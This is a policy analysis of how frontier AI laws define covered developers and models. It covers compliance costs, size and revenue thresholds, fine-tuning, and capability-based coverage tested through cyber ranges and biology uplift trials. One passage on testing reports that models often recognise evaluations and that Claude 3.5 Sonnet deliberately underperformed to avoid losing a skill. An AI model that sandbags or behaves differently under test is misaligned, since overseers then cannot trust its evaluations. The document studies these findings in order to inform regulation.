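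Those percentages depend heavily on what counts as the cost of a model. The Future Society assumed that a developer buys its chips outright and spends €41 million a year on staff, even for the smallest model. It based the staff figure on half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. With a €5 million payroll, the share at 10^24 FLOP rises from 1.3% to a little over 3%. The same compliance bill would be about 16% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, but that overstates the burden because it leaves out the developer's other costs. For a lean developer, the burden is probably a single-digit percentage, which is noticeable but unlikely to decide whether the company trains the model.

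The closest thing to an official US estimate of the compliance burden comes from a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 under Executive Order 14110. A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it was planning a training run above 10^26 operations or had a very large computing cluster. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its security measures and test results, and 7 days to answer any follow-up questions. After a qualifying quarter, it would have had to file for the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing to report. BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and estimated that compliance would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024).

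BIS did not convert its estimate of 5,000 hours a year into dollars. Rinehart divides the hours among 15 companies and gets 333 each. That is about $33,500 a year at the $100.61 an hour that the California economists allowed for lawyers. If only five companies qualified, each would spend 1,000 hours and about $100,000. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low, and the head of a payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each firm. Even the higher figure is under 1% of the price of a training run at 10^26 FLOP, which Pistillo and Villalobos put at roughly $100 million. But these estimates cover only reporting, because BIS did not propose requiring a safety framework or yearly audit.

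Official estimates of paperwork are often poor. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 estimates by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year burden of the BIS rule, and they gave 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He presents these as a rough check on the official number, but we can't tell which is closest without a record of how many hours companies actually spent.

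There are few estimates of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act would cost a developer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimated that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice low millions of dollars a year. New York will charge large frontier developers for part of its own costs, with each paying a proportional share, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Because so few companies will share these costs, how the state divides them will matter a good deal to a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold.

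### The €400,000 small business

The best-known cost figures in this debate are for the EU AI Act, which is a different kind of law. Most of its burden on ordinary businesses comes from its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students or screens job applicants, and these rules apply regardless of training compute. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* predicted that a small or mid-sized firm with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

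Mueller took his inputs from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS helped write for the European Commission, and CEPS objected to how he used them. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), he applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending. The study had assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that only a company meeting none of the requirements already would bear the full 17%. CEPS thinks the €400,000 came from adding its top estimate for setting up a quality management system from nothing (€330,000) to a year's maintenance (€71,400). Its low estimate for the setup was €193,000, and a company that already has such a system pays much less for its next product.

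The dispute is partly about whether to count the quality system at all. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already have one, so including it would be "misleading". Mueller defended including it. He has a point about small firms, because start-ups are the least likely to have written procedures already. CEPS accepts that the costs are "relevant" for smaller firms, and its correction weakens the €31 billion figure much more than the €400,000 one.

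*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites the 17% and €400,000 figures as upper estimates. Other estimates are similar. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* estimates that a 50-person company making an industrial AI tool would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially, then up to €150,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work* expects the Act's technical standards to cost smaller firms at least about €200,000 a year. Costs on this scale could put a small company out of business, which is a good reason to be careful with laws on high-risk uses. But they have little bearing on a frontier law, which would not cover that company.

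### What counts as small in American law

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 already requires an American agency that proposes a rule through notice and comment to analyse how it would affect small businesses, small nonprofits and small local governments. The agency must also consider alternatives, such as simpler reporting or an exemption, but it does not have to choose the one that is cheapest for small entities. It can skip the analysis if its head certifies that the rule will not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small entities.

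The Regulatory Flexibility Act binds agencies but not Congress, so nobody has to analyze how a threshold written into a statute would affect small firms. A regulator that sets the threshold by rule must do that analysis, or certify that it is unnecessary, each time it proposes a revision.

The protection has a large gap because a federal appeals court held in *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985) that an agency need only consider the small entities its rule directly regulates. If a duty on a large developer raises the price of its model or leads it to withhold the weights, the agency's analysis can omit the harm to start-ups that build on the model. A statute that requires the regulator to weigh the burden on small firms could close this gap by explicitly including indirect effects.

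The Small Business Administration (SBA) defines small businesses by setting a ceiling for each industry, either on yearly revenue or on the number of employees. The highest ceilings BIS quoted in 2024 were $47 million and 1,500 employees. BIS certified that its reporting rule would not significantly affect small entities, reasoning that only "well-resourced technology companies" could afford enough computing for the rule to apply to them.

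Nearly every frontier developer is well resourced, but the SBA's ceilings don't count money raised from investors. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had ten employees and no product when it raised $1 billion in September 2024. It would have been under both ceilings unless an investor controlled it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million in revenue would be a "large frontier developer". Because its revenue would average $20 million a year, it could also be a small business under a revenue ceiling, and the agency writing rules for large developers might have to analyse their effect on small ones. A regulator that wants to protect firms with few resources should write its own size test and count capital as well as revenue.

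### Stopping just below the line

An exemption for small firms gives them a reason to stay small, or to look small. The best evidence comes from France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many duties, including profit-sharing with its staff and stricter procedures for mass layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a shortage just above. From this pattern they inferred that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on a firm's labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if French wages could fall freely.

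Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, studied the same cluster and found much less damage. In their model, most of the cost is a one-time expense of about one year of an average employee's salary, incurred when the firm first reaches 50 employees. The continuing cost is equivalent to a payroll tax of only 0.04%. They estimated that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. The French evidence therefore strongly suggests that firms respond to a size threshold, but it is a weak basis for estimating how much economic harm results.

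Some of the response may be misreporting. In 2010, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, at the French statistics office Insee, found that the cluster at 49 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in firms' tax returns. That suggests that some firms reporting 49 employees on their returns really had more.

How far this applies to AI depends on whether the threshold is set in revenue or compute. A developer has little reason to hold its revenue below $500 million. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of its revenue at the threshold, and it would have to turn away customers to avoid them. Compute is much easier to adjust. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, giving up about 6% of the computation and very little of the model's ability. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had stopped there. Developers are therefore more likely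 to cluster just below the compute threshold, which decides whether they have any duties at all, than just below the revenue threshold.

Lawmakers can make a size threshold less abrupt by giving firms time to comply after they cross it. Since 2020, a growing French firm has had to stay above the threshold for five years in a row before many of the duties apply. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act allows much less time. It tests a developer's revenue and spending every month, and once the law has been in force for a year, a developer that first qualifies as large has 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. That is short for a company that has never done either, but five years would be far too long because AI models from five years ago are now mostly obsolete. A year seems a fair compromise for the audit, with the framework due sooner.

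### Testing the revenue exemption

One hypothetical developer is a laboratory that has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI research in the past year and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but has sold nothing. Another is a team of 30 people who spent $10 million on computing to distil a leading company's model into a smaller one with similar abilities, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

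| Scheme | Rich laboratory, no revenue | Small team, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE Act as amended | Model and incident reports only | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | All duties | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Model and incident reports only | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | All duties, because of research spending | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | All duties | Only if the Commission designates the model |

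The laboratory is exempt from the heavier duties under the American laws only because it has no sales. It is not the kind of struggling small firm that size exemptions are meant to help. It has spent enough to train one of the world's larger models, and even the €5 million compliance bill in the earlier example would be well under 1% of its budget.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a spending test that would have covered a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Hochul had complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*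 (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments to bring it into line with California's law. The amendments replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test, which excludes such a laboratory. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing the group of large developers.

The FRONTIER Act could fix this by letting a developer qualify through either revenue or spending, as Anthropic's proposal does, instead of requiring both. That would cover the laboratory but not start-ups, which have neither $1 billion to spend nor enough revenue. The revenue threshold would also have to rise, because at $50 million over three years it would cover small firms that had trained a model above the compute threshold.

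Repealing every revenue exemption would still leave the small team uncovered, because it falls below the compute threshold. The original RAISE Act came closest to covering it. New York's legislators had evidently considered cheap copies of powerful models, since that version counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The team's model would have qualified, but the team itself would not have been covered, because the bill applied only to companies that had spent $100 million in total.

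### When a small firm alters someone else's model

Most small AI firms fine-tune a large model that another company has trained, or build software around it, instead of training one from scratch. Whether safety rules cover these downstream modifiers depends on how much they can change a model before the law treats the result as their own.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, instead used fixed thresholds of 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning and a cost of more than $10 million. The original developer would have stayed responsible for copies modified below those thresholds.

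For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the European and Californian thresholds are nearly the same, since a third of 10^26 is 3.3 × 10^25. They differ greatly for an original model trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, around the size that the largest training runs may now have reached. The European threshold rises to 1.7 × 10^27, so a firm could use more than sixteen times the American frontier threshold to modify the model and still not become its provider. The Californian threshold would have stayed the same, which is 0.6% of this model's original compute. A threshold set as a share of the original compute is better for identifying substantially new models, while a fixed one is better for identifying firms with serious resources but needs revising as computing gets cheaper.

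Neither test covers small firms for now. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a third test, which would count fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original compute. They calculate that this much fine-tuning would cost more than $15 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, and conclude that only large organisations could afford it. All three tests are weak because they measure how much computation a firm used and not what it did to the model, and removing a model's safeguards can take very little computation.

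The FRONTIER Act is less clear about who counts as a developer. Its count of training compute includes any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a ten-person start-up downloads an open-weight model above the 10^26 compute threshold and fine-tunes it for a day, one reading is that the original model's compute counts toward the start-up's total. The start-up must then publish a report and notify the government of serious incidents. On another reading, only the start-up's own compute counts, so it has neither duty. The second reading fits the sponsors' stated aims much better, but the first is a natural reading of the text. The RAISE Act counts compute in a similar way, so the same ambiguity may arise when it takes effect in January.

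The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office responsible will be "unprepared" and "underpowered". Even good criteria would only determine when a change needs a new public report, not whether the firm making the change is a frontier developer. To settle that, the definition of a frontier developer would need one more sentence stating that computation by an unrelated company does not count unless the firm modifying the model adds some minimum amount of its own.

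Other definitions also cover firms that modify existing AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous outside audits of leading AI companies, counts a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends an existing model, for example by adding the ability to use tools, as many start-ups do. Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law about discrimination by automated systems, puts duties on firms that "intentionally and substantially" modify an AI system, as MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains. Such definitions don't require measuring compute, but they can turn a great many small software companies into covered providers.

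### The start-up objection

Opponents of frontier AI laws often argue that the duties will burden start-ups most and entrench companies that are already large. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a critique by the law firm Burgher Gray of the version signed in December 2025, warns of unintended consequences for "both large incumbents and emerging companies".

Sponsors reply that start-ups are not covered. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says the bill targets a "handful of companies" and "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* supports this, counting five to eight companies under SB 53, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to Mondaq, start-ups and early-stage companies probably fell outside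 the RAISE Act even before it was amended. National Law Review notes that buying an AI product does not by itself make a business a developer under the Act.

The reply is convincing about who has to comply today, apart from the drafting problem with fine-tuning. The objection is stronger for a company growing towards the threshold. Such a company will become subject to several laws at once, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that their reporting deadlines and audit requirements differ. OpenAI can give each state its own compliance team. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue will also manage, but with more difficulty, and a single national standard would help it more than it would help OpenAI.

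Cheaper compliance would weaken the objection further. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. A legislature could write duties that take effect only once that has happened, which would remove much of large firms' advantage. AI can already draft documents and organise test results, so paperwork may soon cost much less than these estimates suggest. Independent audits will be harder to automate, because their value depends on an outsider being willing to vouch for the company. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* concedes that nobody can say how quickly costs will fall, and that hard trade-offs remain until they do.

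The sponsors' reply also depends on somebody updating the thresholds, because a compute threshold that excludes start-ups in 2026 may include some of them by 2030. BIS recognised this in 2024 when it certified that its rule would spare small firms. It said that the number of companies covered would grow over the next few years, and that future updates to the technical conditions "may limit" that growth.

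## How can a definition follow cyber and CBRN capability?

American frontier AI laws don't cover a 30-person team that cheaply copies a powerful model, because they apply based on compute and company size. To cover such a team, legislators would have to define covered systems by what they can do, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Two executive orders and two bills have taken this approach since 2023.

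| Text | Dangers that count | Who decides that a model qualifies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, since rescinded) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, as examples | The developer, using compute thresholds until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions | Compulsory reports to the government |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Cyberattacks | The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Voluntary government access before release |
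| H.R. 9477 (bill, June 2026) | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, theft of weights, automated AI research | The Commerce Secretary, by regulation | Incident reports within seven days |
| Senator Warner's bill (July 2026) | Any serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety | The provider, with tests from a new federal board | Compulsory NSA access 21 days before release, and registration |

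### Two executive orders and two bills

Executive Order 14110's definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It also covered models that someone could "easily" modify to perform that well. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refused to help with an attack would still qualify if it had the underlying ability. No developer had to apply this wording, because the Commerce Department had not replaced the interim compute thresholds when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

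Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, revived the wording in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) covers a model, or a system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. Warner left out the minimum size, the general-purpose requirement, and any compute figure, so a small model trained only on genomes could qualify. He also left out the word "easily", so a literal reading covers the many harmless models that engineers could make dangerous with enough further training, which is far more than Warner could have intended.

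The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of officials and outside experts to work out which capabilities are dangerous enough and how to test for them. However, the definition does not depend on the board's conclusions, and the bill sets no date for the first tests. The duty to give the NSA access would take effect as soon as the bill became law, so providers would have to interpret the definition themselves until the board finished its work. A provider that misread the definition could be fined at least $100,000 a day, but the Attorney General would first have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access.

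The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would delegate more. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation and designate the models and developers that pass them. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things that developers must report, including speeding up serious cyberattacks and giving CBRN uplift, which is help that makes someone more capable than other available tools would.

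Using the same list for coverage and for reporting leaves a gap in reporting. A developer must report a dangerous capability within seven days of learning about it, but only if its model is already covered. If the Secretary set thresholds by capability alone, a developer that found such a capability in an uncovered model would not have to report it, and the Secretary might never learn that the model should be covered. The Secretary could avoid this by designating some models by compute or spending, which the words "or other" allow. The bill also covers firms that fine-tune a model past a threshold, but only if the model was already covered. A firm that made an uncovered model dangerous by fine-tuning it would come under the bill only if fine-tuning counts as developing or training the model.

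Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is narrower than any of these. It directs officials to build classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a level above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It also provides for no CBRN test, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking.

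### Testing a model to find out whether it must be tested

Developers can't measure a model's abilities until they have at least partly trained it, which is too late for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Coverage would also depend on test results, so if only covered developers had to test, nobody would have to test a model whose status is unknown. Requiring every developer to test would impose costs on thousands of harmless projects.

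Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. A tester who asks one question and gets a refusal learns little about what a determined user could get out of the model. Testers usually find more ability when they give the model software tools, let it work for longer, allow repeated attempts or train it further on the task. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques of this kind. Most raised scores on a relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. A rule that names a test but no level of effort would therefore reward developers who test lightly. The regulator has to specify the tools, the budget and the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

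Models may also recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. Recognition matters if the model then performs differently, as some have. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues let models discover that their developers would remove their arithmetic skill if they scored highly, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave wrong answers on purpose.

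A high score is much better evidence of what a model can do than a low one. A model that completes a difficult attack plainly has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, may have had poor tools or may not have tried. Testers can check whether the model tried by briefly training it on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps, but they need access to the weights or the developer's cooperation.

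A law could cover a model once tests demonstrate a dangerous capability, or it could cover the model until tests rule the capability out. The choice matters when test results are inconclusive. OpenAI reported that early results for its Astra model, then unreleased, were strong enough that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating. It gives a model that rating if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Covering models until tests rule the capability out would include more harmless ones. But it would weaken Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that capability thresholds discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that did little testing would stay covered.

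### Classified criteria

The White House finished its framework under Executive Order 14409 by early August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cited a Politico report that officials planned to vet only the top products from American developers and leave out cheaper software. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers.

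Officials have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Developers who saw them could train a model to do badly on them, or accidentally include them in training data, and attackers could use a realistic set of hacking problems. These reasons apply much less to the general level of ability that triggers a review. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. It gives the example of export controls, where the government has for decades published technical limits for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

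Unpredictable decisions have already disrupted access to AI models. De Mooy writes that in the eight weeks after Trump signed the order, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a restricted release for two weeks, both without published criteria. Customers who had built services on Anthropic's models lost access without warning. Smaller developers also object to unequal access to the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read it, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

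Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would allow outside checking without publishing the tests. However, it would take more time, and 30 days is already short.

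*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes published hazard levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Within six months, federal agencies would set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and attach safeguards to each level. A regulator will probably have to publish something like this once covered providers face penalties. American courts can set aside a penalty if the regulator never gave fair notice of what the rule required, so a secret threshold that works in a voluntary scheme could fail in a compulsory one. The regulator could publish a description such as "can take over a defended company network without human help" and keep the test network secret.

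### A cheap filter, then a test

The usual way to avoid the circularity is to define coverage in two stages. The developer first checks its model against an easily applied public measure, most often training compute. A model above the threshold must then undergo a capability test, and the result determines whether the heavier duties apply. De Mooy recommends a version of this, with a public screen on compute or capability followed by classified tests.

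A filter should be set much lower than a threshold that decides coverage on its own, because a dangerous model below the filter goes untested, while the developer of a harmless model above it only has to pay for a test. The 30-person team's model used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a filter at 10^26 or even 10^25 would miss it, but a filter at 10^24 would catch it along with many ordinary models. A regulator could keep the work manageable by starting with short automated question sets and reserving the expensive tests for models that do well on those, but a specialised model may do badly on general questions and be dropped too early.

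Besides using compute, a regulator could require the second-stage test when a developer of any size has trained its model on the outputs of a covered one, or when a model scores above a set level on a public benchmark. Further training can change a model after it has passed, so De Mooy would pair the screen with checks for material changes after the main training run. Without such checks, a developer could test an early version and release a much stronger one.

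The two-stage approach still depends on someone running the second stage well and on the regulator replacing its tests as models outgrow them. Recent results in cybersecurity show how quickly models can outgrow a test.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. It imitates a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened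 cyber range* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find.

Each model started with a computer on the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated fault ended another run early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had at most a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all of them.

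Simpler tests could easily have missed the difference between the older and newer models. The security company Irregular also tested both, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives their scores on short, separate tasks. In network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. A regulator relying on that test would have concluded that the two were nearly equal, even though GPT-6 Astra could take over AISI's network every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never could. A capability threshold needs tasks hard enough that models near the threshold sometimes fail them.

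AISI's result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. No security staff were watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, so the test mostly measured what they could do once inside. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

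Irregular's other findings are a reason for caution about defended targets. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's and AISI's results appear to conflict, but both may be right because the two organisations used different targets and AISI's models benefited from the configuration error. A law that uses a phrase like "hardened target" would therefore need to give it a technical definition.

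AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed in the test, and better tools or a human partner could improve their results. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

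AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The test is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the public versions, but it is the right setting for a definition such as Executive Order 14110's, which counted a model's underlying ability whether or not safeguards limited it. The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which is strong evidence that they belong above a cyber capability threshold. The result doesn't show how many real attacks would follow, or how much the models would help a human attacker, which AISI did not measure.

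Running such a test is cheap. Twelve attempts by each of 300 models, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, would cost about $600,000 in usage, though weak models might use more time before failing. Building the test is harder. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In April, the leading model had only just become the first to beat AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. A regulator could therefore keep the wording of a cyber threshold the same for years and still need a new test for it every few months.

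### Measuring biological uplift

Testers can watch a model carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on a cyber range. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a biological weapon, so researchers measure parts of the problem with written questions or with harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. These two methods give very different results.

Models had outperformed most experts on written questions by early 2025. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The test measures a model's knowledge, but a beginner might not know what to ask the model or be able to use the answer.

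In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared beginners using language models with beginners using only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models' full capability.

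The laboratory evidence is much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks resembling stages of virus research. About 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, or roughly four people against five. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that model help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

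The two trials are compatible because models can help a beginner reason through a problem on a screen long before they can teach the beginner to handle cells and equipment reliably. A regulator's choice of test therefore largely determines which models a threshold covers. A threshold at expert-level written performance would have covered o3 in April 2025, while one requiring a clear improvement in laboratory work might have covered no language model that summer.

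Hong's trial is the better guide to what a complete novice could do in a laboratory with the models of mid-2025, and its results are reassuring. It is a poor guide to the far stronger models of December 2026. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only the knowledge. There is some evidence that such scientists are interested in getting it from AI models. CBS News reported that Anthropic had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. The report does not establish whether Claude would have helped them succeed.

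Laboratory trials are also too slow to run on every model. Hong and colleagues ran theirs from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, developers had moved on to newer models. A practical rule would use written and computer-based tests for each model, with an occasional laboratory trial to check what the scores mean. If a later trial found a large benefit, the regulator could lower the pass mark. If the trial found no benefit, the regulator would have grounds to raise the pass mark, but should first check how well participants had used the models.

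Most of the public evidence on CBRN capability is about biology. Nuclear capability is particularly hard for outsiders to test because many of the correct answers are classified, so a developer needs the government's help even to grade a model's answers. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on such tests since 2024. A threshold that treats the four CBRN fields alike would rest on much better evidence in biology than in the other three.

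### Specialised biological models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict the effect of a mutation or propose a new sequence, but they can't hold a conversation, so a test in which a beginner asks the model for advice would miss them. They are also much smaller than frontier language models. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

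Evo 2, an open-weight model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, shows the effect of a separate threshold for biological models. *Genome Modeling and Design across All Domains of Life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) reports that the largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 22 times the order's biological threshold, but about 2% of the American frontier threshold and 22% of the European one. None of the American state laws would treat Evo 2 as a frontier model.

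The smaller version of Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 2.4 trillion letters. The same formula gives 1.008 × 10^23, less than 1% above the order's threshold. The formula is too rough to determine whether the model actually exceeded the threshold.

King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This shows that a model with a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute can do something in biology that a test of general chatbots would not look for. The research was legitimate and has possible medical uses, and it does not show that a model could design a virus dangerous to people.

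Compute is an even rougher guide to danger for biological models than for language models, because the danger depends so heavily on the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and found that the model performed poorly on them as a result. Another developer could use the same compute and include those viruses. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would treat the two models alike, and would also cover models built for harmless work such as crop breeding. The threshold makes more sense as a filter that leads to a test, or to a question about the training data, than as a definition of a dangerous model.

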